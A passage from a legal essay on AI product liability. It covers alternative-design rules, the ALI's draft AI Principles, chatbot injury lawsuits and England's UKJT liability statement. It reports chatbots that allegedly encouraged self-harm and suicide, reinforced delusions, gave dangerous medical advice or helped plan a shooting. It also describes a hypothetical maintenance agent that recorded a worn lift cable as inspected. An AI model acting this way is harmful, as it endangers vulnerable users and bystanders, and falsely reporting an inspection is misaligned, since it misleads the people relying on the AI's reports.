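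The federal appeals court asked the state court whether that was the law. The state court held in *Shears v. Ethicon, Inc.* (Bunn, 2024) that it was not. None of the authorities listed under the instruction supported it, and one was an earlier ruling in the same litigation in which the federal court had relied on the instruction itself. The preface to the expert-drafted instructions carried a warning in capital letters that they did not bind judges, but a federal judge had found them persuasive enough to decide the issue.

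The court did require an alternative design, drawing this requirement from its own 1979 decision. The design must have been feasible when the manufacturer made the product, and it must have "substantially reduced" the risk of the claimant's specific injury. Section 2(b) requires only that the design reduce or avoid the risk. The court thought this too lenient to claimants, so it rejected the section's definition and overruled a lower state court that had adopted it the year before. The Product Liability Advisory Council (2023), a manufacturers' association, had urged the court to adopt section 2(b) to stay in the mainstream. Its members got the substance of the rule, though not the ALI's wording.

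### Why the two sides count the same states differently

West Virginia is hard to classify because of *Shears*. Baird (2024), writing for defence lawyers, reported the decision as a clear ruling that claimants must prove an alternative design, but a critic of the Third Restatement could just as accurately list it as a rejection. Illinois is also hard to classify. Bexis counted it as having adopted section 2 based on a 2007 decision, but the Illinois Supreme Court expressly declined to adopt the section the following year in *Mikolajczyk*. Twerski and Henderson acknowledged the refusal but argued that it had "little meaning", since the court had borrowed the factors in the section's Comments.

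Some of the disagreement is about which body of law to count. The Reporters list Delaware and Michigan among the twenty jurisdictions whose courts require an alternative design, but neither state recognises strict liability for products. Bexis considered section 2 irrelevant to Delaware for that reason. In Pennsylvania, a claimant must show an alternative design in negligence but not in strict liability (McConnell 2025).

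The larger disagreement is over whether to count the rules courts state or the evidence claimants present. Critics rely on the opinions, in which many courts state that an alternative design is optional. The Reporters rely on the evidence in cases that reached a jury, and they found that claimants in ordinary design cases almost always offered an alternative. In Connecticut, for example, they found no reported case of that kind in which a claimant reached the jury without one.

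That finding is weaker than it looks. A competent lawyer will show the jury a safer design whenever there is one, because it is persuasive evidence. According to a 2011 article quoted in *Shears*, West Virginia lawyers "almost always" did so even before the court had decided whether they had to. The practice therefore doesn't show what would happen to a claimant who had no alternative, and reported decisions leave out the cases that lawyers turned away. The finding also has exceptions, such as a 2007 case in which a Florida appeal court upheld a smoker's verdict on consumer expectations despite finding that her lawyers had offered no reasonable alternative to the cigarettes that harmed her. The Reporters' evidence supports their claim about the typical case, but the critics are right about the stated law, which matters most to a claimant with an unusual case.

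### A chatbot that encourages self-harm

Harm from an AI system could easily be such a case. Suppose a sixteen-year-old tells a companion chatbot over several weeks that he wants to die, the chatbot encourages him, and he injures himself. His parents sue the developer. Courts are still deciding whether software is a product (Geistfeld, *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, 2025). If it is, the parents must also identify a fault in the design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court allowed claims about a chatbot's features, such as inadequate age checks, but not about the content of its replies (Bexis, 2025).

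The easiest alternative to prove would probably be an output filter, a second program that checks each reply and blocks those that encourage self-harm. An expert could run the boy's recorded conversations through the chatbot with and without a filter. Because a chatbot's answers vary from run to run, the expert would measure how often each version encourages self-harm. If the original did so in 40 of 1,000 runs and the filtered version in 10, the filter would have cut the risk by three-quarters. That would satisfy the first half of section 2(b), and probably West Virginia's requirement of a substantial reduction. The same evidence might fail in Louisiana or Ohio, where the claimant must show that the alternative would have prevented the harm. The developer could reply that a strict filter also cuts off distressed people whom the chatbot would have helped, much as a rigid car seat might injure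 drivers in other crashes. The jury would then need evidence about those users too.

It is harder to prove that further training would have worked. The parents could argue that the developer should have trained the model to recognise a crisis and direct the user to help. But federal judges have excluded experts who had not properly tested their ideas, including one who proposed a child-resistant cigarette lighter and another who proposed a different coffee maker. An expert who merely asserts that more training would have worked could also be excluded. Testing the idea means retraining the model and then checking that it hasn't become worse at other tasks. Outsiders can do that if the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. Otherwise, they would need the developer's cooperation or a court order.

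Under the Comments to section 2(b), a different model already on the market could also serve as the alternative design if it does much the same job at lower risk and comparable cost. This would help the parents, because their expert could send the same messages to a rival's chatbot without access to the internals of either system. The developer would answer that the rival's chatbot is a general assistant, not a companion. In 2008 a New York court rejected "light" cigarettes as an alternative to regular ones because they were no substitute. If the parents' complaint is that nobody should sell artificial companions to children, they are attacking a whole category of product and would have to rely on the Comment that the Reporters reluctantly included. Iowa's Supreme Court refused to apply that Comment to trampolines in 2006.

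For each of these alternatives, the best evidence would often be in the developer's files. Justice Traynor, whom Lawfare quotes on the origins of strict liability, said that manufacturing processes were often "valuable secrets" beyond the public's understanding. Conversation logs and internal safety tests are today's equivalent. If the developer had built a filter and left it out to keep users talking, its own records would prove the parents' case at less expense than expert testimony. But the parents would have to get far enough in the lawsuit to obtain those records, and a judge who demands a detailed alternative at the outset could end the case before they do. The company that deployed the chatbot may control the filter and the age checks while the developer controls the training, so each could argue that the other should have adopted the safer design.

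Most courts judge a product by what its maker could have known and done at the time of sale, but a minority use the knowledge available at the time of trial. The difference matters more for AI than for car seats because AI safety techniques can improve greatly in the years between an injury and a verdict. Under the minority rule, a developer could be liable for omitting a filter that had not been invented when the product was sold.

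The consumer expectations test would spare the parents most of this. They could argue that no ordinary user expects a chatbot to encourage suicide, and that jurors don't need an expert to see this. California allows the test only when users' everyday experience shows that a design violated minimum safety assumptions. Its Supreme Court gave the example of a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight. Encouraging a child to hurt himself seems closer to the exploding car than to a subtle choice about seats. The developer would argue that the public doesn't yet have settled expectations of chatbots. Zarella noted that the test has this weakness for new products generally.

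### Malfunctions and the "perfection tax"

Section 3 of the Third Restatement offers another route, which does not require an alternative design. A jury may infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from a defect and this one was not solely the result of other causes. The drafters' example is a new aircraft whose wings fall off in normal flight. Twerski and Henderson describe these as cases in which the product fails at its "manifestly intended function". A chatbot that encourages self-harm despite a filter meant to prevent it might seem to qualify.

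In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (July 2026), Mark Geistfeld argues that this result would be perverse. He is a Reporter for the ALI's AI project alongside Ramakrishnan, though the article is his own. On his reading, the Third Restatement treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer manifestly intended. That works for an airbag, which engineers design to inflate when sensors detect specific physical triggers. If it follows those specifications and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. But AI developers usually write safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every harmful reply that gets through then departs from the developer's intention, so the developer is strictly liable however good the filter was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". If a rival installed no filter, its product would not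 depart from any such intention, and the parents would have to prove a reasonable alternative design, so the more careful company would be easier to sue.

Geistfeld traces the problem to a misreading of section 402A. The Third Restatement's drafters assumed, like Priest, that the section was about manufacturing defects, and so dropped its consumer expectations test as redundant. Drawing on Green (2009), *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*, Geistfeld argues that section 402A was about malfunctions that frustrate consumers' expectations, whatever their cause. Twerski and Henderson partly conceded this in 2009, accepting that the drafters of section 402A also had in mind some designs that defeat their own purpose. Geistfeld would return to asking whether the product performed more dangerously than consumers expected. People adequately warned that a filter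 is imperfect do not expect it to catch everything, so a single failure would not prove a malfunction.

Whether developers would face the liability Geistfeld fears depends on what a court takes the intended design to be. A judge could treat the design as the filter the developer built, with its known error rate, instead of the goal behind it. If the developer expected the filter to miss one harmful reply in fifty, a miss would be consistent with the design. The judge could also hold that imperfect filters ordinarily let some harmful replies through without being defective, in which case section 3 would not apply. Geistfeld has found a real ambiguity, but existing law gives courts ways to avoid the result he fears.

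His remedy also relies heavily on warnings. McConnell quotes Twerski's view that in almost all jurisdictions a manufacturer cannot escape a design claim by giving a warning. The two positions are compatible if a warning defeats only the inference of malfunction and the parents can still challenge the design. They would then again have to prove an alternative design, with the developer holding much of the evidence. And a warning that an adult reads when signing up may barely change what a distressed teenager expects weeks later.

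### Taking a side while courts are divided

Courts widely adopted section 402A but disputed section 2(b), although both Reporters' teams could claim to be describing results that courts already reached. In 1964 few courts had a settled doctrine of strict products liability to defend. By 1997 most states had decades of precedent built on section 402A, and organised lawyers on both sides knew what a change would cost their clients. According to Jotwell, the Third Restatement became orthodoxy in the academy while it provoked controversy in the courts. Scholarly agreement was not enough to persuade judges to give up their own case law. AI today has little precedent, as strict products liability did in 1964, but many organised interests would fight over a draft, as they did in 1997.

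The dispute over accuracy also harmed the text in a way a dispute over policy alone might not have. Because the Reporters defended section 2(b) as the majority rule, opponents could attack it by counting states, and judges who liked its reasoning could still object to its description of the law. Twerski maintains that when the law is moving in one direction, Reporters may "for justifiable reasons, take sides on the issue". Keating asks whether a Restatement might instead acknowledge the conflict and set out each position in its strongest form. That would have been more candid, but trial judges would still have had to choose between the positions. The ALI's AI project takes the form of Principles, so its drafters will not have to defend a count of states, but they will have to win the argument on policy.

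Section 2(b) influenced the law even in states that rejected it. Illinois adopted its list of factors, West Virginia defined its own requirement partly by contrast with the ALI's, and lawyers across the country now argue design cases in terms of alternative designs. But the West Virginia decision came 26 years after Section 2(b) was published, and states still disagree about how much safer an alternative must be. An ALI text that took a side on AI could likewise give courts a common vocabulary, but developers could still face different standards in different states for a long time.

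## Whether there is enough AI case law to restate

The American Law Institute (ALI) chose Principles for its AI project because it thought courts had made too little law on the subject to restate. In the institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Geistfeld said there was "not yet a sufficient body of caselaw that could be usefully restated". He noted that the first chatbot cases were largely about copyright and privacy. Legislators and federal regulators were working on their own AI rules, and he thought principles grounded in the common law could be useful to them.

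People who blame AI systems for injuries have filed many more suits since then. If those suits have produced enough law, the ALI could now state rules in a Restatement, which would carry more authority. If they haven't, the project's influence in court will depend on how willing judges are to follow mere recommendations.

### What the ALI is drafting

The ALI has limited the project to bodily injury and property damage, which it regards as the core problem. It left copyright, defamation and privacy to separate Restatement projects, though it may widen the AI project later. The current limits clearly cover both the visitor who broke her leg in the lift case and a teenager who injures himself after a chatbot encourages him.

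It is less clear whether the Principles would cover a mental breakdown without physical injury. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reports that North Carolina parents sued Google after their thirteen-year-old daughter spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with the company's AI. The Principles might cover only part of such a case, depending on whether she suffered physical harm. They would probably not cover the suit over deepfake images described in The National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

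Geistfeld listed several features of AI that he expected to raise hard questions under existing doctrine, and the lift case illustrates most of them. The developer built a general-purpose model and may never have thought about lifts. It may be impossible to explain why the model recorded a worn cable as inspected. A software company may have turned the model into a maintenance agent before the warehouse operator bought it, so a court would have to divide responsibility among three businesses. If the software company built on an open-source model, it may have had no contract with the developer. A jury has fewer human decisions to judge when the agent does more on its own. The same model may also be used in hospitals and banks, which have different customs.

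The ALI first appointed Ramakrishnan as Associate Reporter and now lists him as a Reporter. According to the American Law Institute's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025), the first Preliminary Draft was discussed at a project meeting in autumn 2025. A second followed on 26 June 2026. According to a one-paragraph summary in the *ALI Reporter* (2026), the ALI's quarterly newsletter, the second draft contained a revised table of contents for the project's first phase, five sections from the first chapter and three from the third.

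The first chapter was almost entirely new, because it now starts from AI models and systems instead of computer algorithms. The change probably matters for deciding who is responsible, because a developer usually releases a model, while a deployer often assembles the system around it, including the instructions, filters and tools that affect how it behaves.

The third chapter is about whether AI is a product or a service. Under section 19 of the Third Restatement, a product is ordinarily a tangible thing, although electricity and some other items qualify if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way to tangible things. Services are never products, and a person injured by a service normally has to prove negligence. The draft did not define a defect.

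Only ALI members and project participants can read the drafts. Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), a law firm's summary of an interview with Geistfeld, claims that the drafts are already beginning to shape legal and academic discussion. Any such influence has to come through those members and participants.

The ALI scheduled another meeting for 30 October 2026 to discuss a further Preliminary Draft. Its members did not vote on any AI text at their annual meeting in May 2026, so they could approve one in the usual way no earlier than May 2027. Courts can act quickly once members approve a text. For example, Connecticut's Supreme Court adopted a Comment from the Restatement on tort remedies in 2025, a year before the members finished approving that project.

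### Many suits, few rulings

Chatbot users and their families have brought most of the recent injury suits, and the claims go beyond the suicides that drew early publicity. Some concern medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a woman's parents blame her death on a schedule ChatGPT designed for tapering off her anti-seizure medication. They allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. If a court agreed, it might judge the chatbot by the standards of doctors instead of those of software companies. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a pastor sued after following advice that he says led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

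Other suits concern suicide and self-harm. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* covers a suit by a Canadian mother whose daughter died. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die* (2026) covers a family's claim that the chatbot reinforced a woman's delusions before her suicide. A man with bipolar disorder makes a similar claim about his own delusions in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

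A widow has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband, who may never have used the product. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also invokes the First Amendment, a defense the widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the judge rules on the duty to warn, the decision will address what a developer owes to strangers whom a user attacks, on which chatbot cases have so far offered little guidance.

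These reports describe nine private suits against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, brought another in August 2025, and other claimants filed seven more at once that November, so OpenAI has faced at least 17 and probably more. Google faces the North Carolina suit, and Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, faced several over the deaths of minors (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Geistfeld wrote in 2024 that the first cases were largely about copyright and privacy, but he could not have written that in late 2026.

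The number of legal rulings has grown much more slowly. The best known is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, and decided three points that a drafter could use:

- The chatbot app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's complaints about its features.
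- Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public.
- The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

All three rulings were preliminary. The defendants had asked the judge to dismiss the case, and at that stage a court assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true. She therefore did not decide whether the design was defective or the defendants had been careless. As a federal judge applying Florida law, she also could not bind the state's courts.

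The case will not produce an appellate opinion, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas reached similar agreements with Character.AI. Settlements don't create precedent, and because the parties did not disclose the terms, other lawyers can't use them to estimate what a similar claim is worth. Character.AI, the defendant in the leading ruling, went bankrupt in October 2026. A bankruptcy filing ordinarily halts lawsuits against the company, so another ruling involving it is unlikely soon.

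Trial judges have also considered section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post. According to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, courts have rejected that defence for chatbots. The statute fits awkwardly where a company's own model composes the words. Rejecting the defence removes an obstacle for claimants but does not determine how much testing a careful developer does.

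*Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case, is probably the closest a court has come to deciding the standard of care for AI developers. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia trial judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because Walters had not shown negligence. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them. The judge reasoned that if merely releasing a system known to make mistakes were negligent, OpenAI would in effect be strictly liable. That reasoning could apply to physical injuries, but defamation has its own rules on fault, and the American Law Institute has excluded it from its AI project.

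At least one case has also ended in a large verdict. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system killed Naibel Benavides and seriously injured her companion. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages plus punitive damages came to about $243 million. A verdict that large will influence settlements, but juries give no reasons, so a drafter cannot derive a rule from it about how a driver-assistance system should behave.

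A Restatement rests mainly on appellate decisions, in which judges explain the rule they are applying. By early December 2026, no appellate court appears to have decided what care the developer of a foundation model owes to people it might injure. Geistfeld told Ballard Spahr's interviewer in May 2026 that there was still relatively little case law specific to AI, and he was right about this question, which is the most important one here.

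The first appellate decisions are also likely to come from very few states. Seven of the nine suits described above are in California courts, including those brought by the Florida pastor and the Canadian mother. California's judges may therefore settle much of the law on chatbots before most other states consider it. The ALI could describe that law accurately, but a Restatement based on one or two states' law would be less representative of American courts than Restatements usually are.

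### How much law is enough

The ALI's reasons for declining to restate AI law in 2024 look strict compared with its approval of section 402A, which had little direct support in the cases. But Prosser, who drafted section 402A, could draw on a pattern of results. No such pattern is visible for AI, where most of the cases are new and the older ones have tended to settle.

A stronger argument for a Restatement is that the relevant law already exists in the general rules of negligence and products liability. Appellate courts have also decided cases similar to those AI could raise. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but it suggested in passing that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be one. A chatbot that gives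 advice on tapering medication has something in common with both the book and the software.

Geistfeld's approach depends on such analogies. He described the project's task as working out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". He thinks many of the difficulties with AI resemble those courts have already faced in cases about drugs, toxic substances and medical malpractice, where nobody can trace exactly how one person came to harm.

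The analogy could apply to the chatbot that encouraged self-harm. Some courts accept that a chemical probably caused a claimant's disease if exposure more than doubles the rate at which people develop it. If the rate exactly doubles, the chemical causes half of the cases among exposed people, and above that it is the more likely cause. The filter cut the chatbot's harmful replies by three-quarters, so there is a 75% chance that it would have prevented any given one. That exceeds the 50% a civil claimant needs, even though nobody can explain why the model wrote the reply. The parents would still have to prove that the reply led their son to injure himself. Other courts distrust the doubling rule, and the calculation's accuracy depends on how closely the test runs match the boy's real conversations.

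Existing law can therefore supply a method, but deciding whether it suits AI still takes judgment. No high court has yet applied the method to AI, so a Restatement that did so would invite Scalia's objection. The ALI had a similar reason for issuing Principles rather than a Restatement on corporate compliance, where much of the law came from settlements and prosecutors' decisions that bind only those involved.

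### Do courts follow Principles?

Judges can cite Principles as persuasive authority, just as they can cite a Restatement, but they seem to do so much less often. The highlights in the ALI's annual report for the year to June 2025 include six state high courts that adopted sections of its work, all from Restatements. The US Supreme Court cited the ALI in seven cases that term, always to a Restatement or the Model Penal Code. Some difference is to be expected because the ALI has published fewer Principles than Restatements, and many of them are for readers other than judges. Three earlier texts give a better idea of when courts find Principles useful.

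The most successful was the *Principles of Corporate Governance*, which the ALI completed in the early 1990s. In *Cuker v. Mikalauskas* (1997), shareholders of PECO Energy, a Philadelphia utility, sued its managers on the company's behalf, alleging that they had been careless about collecting overdue bills. A committee of outside directors investigated and concluded that the suit was not in the company's interest, and the board asked the court to end it. Pennsylvania had little law on when a board could do that. The state's Supreme Court decided that boards could and adopted ten sections of the *Principles* to govern the procedure. It said the sections were consistent with existing Pennsylvania law and specific enough to guide the trial judge. It also invited lower courts to consider other parts of the *Principles*.

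Other states adopted the text's rule on executives who take business opportunities that their companies might have wanted. Oregon's Supreme Court did so in 1985, when the text was still a draft, and Maine's did so in 1995. In the Maine case, the president of a golf club had bought land next to the course for herself. The court found the older tests hard to apply and preferred the ALI's, which requires an executive to disclose the opportunity and offer it to the company before taking it.

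The same Principles, which judges had used to fill gaps in the law, failed where they conflicted with settled law. In many states, shareholders could sue without first asking the board to act if asking would plainly have been futile. The ALI recommended requiring them to ask in nearly every case. A federal appeals court adopted that recommendation for suits under a federal investment statute, but in *Kamen v. Kemper Financial Services* (1991) the US Supreme Court reversed and held that courts should apply state law instead.

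The *Principles of the Law of Aggregate Litigation*, which the ALI approved in 2009, addressed a similar gap in class actions. The federal rules on class actions do not specify who should get settlement money that goes unclaimed, and trial judges had often given it to charities. Section 3.07 of the Principles tells judges to pay it to class members if that is practical, and otherwise to a recipient whose interests resemble theirs. In *Klier v. Elf Atochem* (2011), a case about pollution from a chemical plant in Texas, a federal appeals court relied on the section to hold that the trial judge should have given the unclaimed money to the most seriously injured claimants, not to local charities. Another federal appeals court used the section in 2015 to reverse a gift to a legal aid organisation. The section was easy to follow because it gave judges a concrete answer about something they controlled.

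Software is the precedent closest to AI, and it is less encouraging. The ALI approved the *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* in 2009, when courts were struggling to apply old contract rules to software licences. Its most contested rule made sellers warrant that their software contained no serious hidden defects they knew about, and did not let them disclaim that warranty. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, usually on opposite sides of the industry, jointly objected. Courts have rarely cited the text since. One likely reason is that judges felt they already had a rule. For years they had applied Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on sales of goods that nearly every state has enacted, to software either directly or by analogy, so few claimants had a reason to propose something less familiar.

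AI injury cases resemble both situations. There is no appellate law on foundation models, just as there was little in Pennsylvania on ending shareholder suits. But judges in AI cases can always rely on the ordinary instruction to use reasonable care, as judges in software cases could rely on the sales code. Courts are therefore most likely to use the Principles on questions that a judge must decide and the general law leaves open, such as whether an AI system is a product and whether a developer must protect strangers from its users. The product question is among the first the Reporters have addressed in their drafts.

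How much testing a careful developer does, by contrast, is ordinarily a question for the jury. Even a judge who agreed with the ALI's recommendation on testing could still give the jurors just the general instruction. The recommendation would affect their verdict only if the judge wrote it into that instruction or let a lawyer or expert witness present it to them.

Principles can also prepare the way for a Restatement. The ALI finished its Principles of Corporate Governance more than thirty years ago and says they offered guidance in an area that was then new and unfamiliar. Courts in Pennsylvania, Oregon and Maine have since adopted parts of them as law, and the ALI is now restating the subject. Principles for AI could follow the same route if enough claimants take their cases to judgment and appeal instead of settling.

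## Expert statements on AI liability in England and Canada

English courts have decided very few claims about harm from AI, and Parliament has passed no general statute on liability for it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English lawyers, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* in July 2026. The ALI is still circulating early drafts of its Principles among its members. The Taskforce's text is a legal statement, a non-binding account of how English law would treat a new technology. Its drafters tried to predict how judges will apply existing law, whereas the ALI's Principles will recommend what judges should do.

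### How the drafters worked

The Taskforce is a group of judges, lawyers and officials that promotes the use of English law for new technology. Its chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is Master of the Rolls, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, and two other judges are members. Six barristers, rather than the three judges, drafted the statement in consultation with eight other experts. One of those experts, Whittaker, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Taskforce set up a subcommittee on AI in December 2024 and that the resulting statement contains no proposals for reform.

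The Taskforce published a draft in mid-January 2026, held an online event about it on 27 January and accepted written comments from anyone until 13 February.

English judges usually deal with a new problem by extending the closest existing rule, and the drafters tried to do the same in advance. For example, they concluded that vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for an employee's careless acts, does not extend to a company's AI agent. The rule requires another legal person to have done wrong, and an AI system is not a legal person. According to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce thinks that few questions about AI are truly new in law, since most involve applying settled principles to new facts.

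That conclusion suits a body whose job is to promote English law. Henderson Chambers' *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that Vos described the project as "an example of English law jurisdictional leadership". The general assurance that English law can cope therefore deserves less weight than the drafters' predictions on particular points, which readers can check against the cases.

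### What a model developer owes to strangers

The drafters expected contracts to settle most disputes between the businesses that build and use AI systems. The visitor in the lift case has no contract with any of the companies behind the software, so she would rely on negligence in England too. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's account of the statement, reports that the further a company is from the accident, the harder it is to determine whether the company owes a duty.

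A radiologist owes a patient a duty of care whether or not she uses AI to read the scan. The company that built the scan-reading tool may also owe the patient a duty if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. A software company that turns a general-purpose model into a maintenance agent is in a similar position, because a manager who reads that a cable has passed inspection has little reason to check it.

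The developer of the underlying model has a better defence. The drafters thought such a developer was unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. The reference to testing is a problem for the visitor, who complains that the developer tested too little. The drafters presumably meant testing by the businesses that adapt a model to a particular job. If so, the developer could blame the software company.

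Her claim would be stronger if the developer had advertised the model for maintenance work. In *You could be liable for not using AI*, Mandagere (2026) notes that a model developer may owe a duty when the use and the harm were foreseeable, and connects this to the Raine family's suit against OpenAI. A company that runs its own chatbot cannot argue that another business chose the use. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT told Adam Raine more than a hundred times to seek crisis help, but that is mainly an argument about breach.

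One sentence of the statement seems to point the other way. A developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes while acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this to mean that more autonomy makes liability more likely. But Whittaker discusses the point under causation, where the issue is whether the AI's own decision breaks the link between someone's carelessness and the injury. The drafters compared an autonomous AI to a child. If an adult carelessly lets a child cause an accident, the child's choice usually does not excuse the adult. On this reading, the visitor would not lose merely because the agent decided to record the cable as inspected, but she would still have to prove duty and breach. The drafters also accepted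 that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the law further, so their prediction is least reliable for the kind of agent in the lift case.

The drafters were more definite about deliberate misuse. A developer is unlikely to be liable for what a criminal does with its model unless the model was obviously dangerous or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The more general the model's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be for the developer to be liable. On this view, the widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting would probably lose in England unless she could show that the company should have noticed and stopped the gunman. The drafters compared a general-purpose developer to a knife maker who knows that some buyers will commit crimes with the knives. A&O Shearman doubts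 the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread harm. It also points to *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal allowed a claim to proceed against a shipbroker who had sold a ship for scrap, knowing that workers in Bangladesh were likely to break it up in dangerous conditions.

The drafters also suggested that a company is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it issues updates to fix risks in its software. A&O Shearman worries that this might discourage companies from issuing such updates, but thinks the risk of being sued for leaving a known fault in place would usually outweigh that. AI developers that host their own models update them frequently, so this could be one of the more practical ways to establish that they owe a duty.

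### Careful use, and careless failure to use AI

On breach, the statement says that industry guidance and expert evidence will be a "useful yardstick" for the standard of care. The judge may need to ask how the company chose and tested its model and whether it should have used AI at all. Where nobody programmed the system's behaviour directly, the judge should examine the training data and the tests of its output. A claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the system's failure very hard to predict.

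The examples are more specific. Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI* (2026) describes one from the January draft, in which a company skips real-world testing of a factory robot that then fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair. The drafters thought a court would probably find the company negligent. That case is easy because the company did no such testing. The developer in the lift case probably did some, so the dispute would be over whether it did enough.

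The drafters gave professionals more detailed advice because English law already judges them by what a reasonable body of their profession would do. A lawyer who uses AI should investigate the system first, understand it well enough to explain it in broad terms, protect confidential information, tell the client and check the output.

Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) advises that a professional may be negligent for not using AI, and gives three examples: a radiologist who does without an affordable tool that is highly effective at finding tumours, an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud across a huge number of similar transactions, and a solicitor who never suggests an AI tool for reviewing a mass of documents. A&O Shearman objects that the choice of tools is ordinarily a matter for professional judgment. The radiologist example seems to rest on the same weighing of cost against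 harm as Learned Hand's formula. But if most competent radiologists still worked without the tool, she could reply that she had met her profession's standard. Her liability would therefore depend mainly on how widely the profession had adopted the tool, so the advice is a prediction about what radiologists will do as well as how judges will rule.

### Missing evidence and unexplained decisions

The drafters acknowledged that it may be impossible to explain why an AI system acted as it did, but they thought English courts had solved similar problems. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to measure the noise its crew was exposed to. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's own breach has made the claim hard to prove, a judge should treat the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The visitor could rely on the same principle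 if the maintenance agent's maker should have kept logs and did not.

Experiments, such as running a system with and without a safeguard, can also fill gaps in the evidence. The filter test on the companion chatbot was one, and its result could help the parents meet the ordinary English test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened without the breach.

Suppose instead that the filter would have cut harmful replies only from 40 to 30 in every 1,000. The chance that it would have prevented any given one is then a quarter, so the parents would fail the ordinary test. They might still succeed under *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), in which workers developed a cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure was responsible, so the House of Lords required only proof that an employer's breach had materially increased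 the risk. Leaving out the filter raised the risk by a third, from 30 in 1,000 to 40. The drafters thought that courts might extend *Fairchild* to AI systems whose workings nobody can reconstruct. But courts created the rule as an exception, and the developer would argue that there is no gap in the evidence, because an experiment showing a 25% chance is evidence against the claim.

### What changed after the consultation

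The text grew from about 90 pages to 130 (the final version's length in Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*), but the main conclusions stayed the same. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) identifies four significant changes.

- **Non-delegable duties.** These duties leave a person liable even when someone else's failure caused the harm. A hospital trust owes one to its patients, so it cannot avoid liability by blaming the maker of a faulty diagnostic tool, though it can seek a contribution from the maker.
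- **Material contribution.** When several wrongdoers together cause one injury, a claimant may not have to show that any one breach was essential to it.
- **Contributory negligence.** A court can reduce the damages of a person who was partly at fault, such as a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists.
- **Defamation.** The drafters stopped sorting AI companies into primary and secondary publishers, and now ask whether a company participated in or authorised the publication.

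The first change could matter a great deal in a case like the lift accident. Employers owe their employees a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work, so if an employee had been in the lift, the warehouse operator would probably be liable even if it had chosen the agent carefully. The visitor, however, would have to show that someone was careless.

The consultation did not resolve the hardest questions. Whittaker lists the position of model developers, highly autonomous systems and opaque decisions as areas of real uncertainty. He also mentions that Parliament may have to fill a gap in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products but, in the drafters' view, does not cover pure software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does cover it. The Law Commission, the official law reform body, is reviewing the Act.

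### The bitcoin precedent

Lawyers expect the statement to influence judges partly because an earlier one did. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Legal statement on cryptoassets and smart contracts* (2019) concluded that English law should in principle treat cryptoassets, such as bitcoins, as property. Vos wrote in the foreword that it was not his role as a judge to endorse the contents. The High Court relied on the 2019 statement 25 days after its publication on 18 November.

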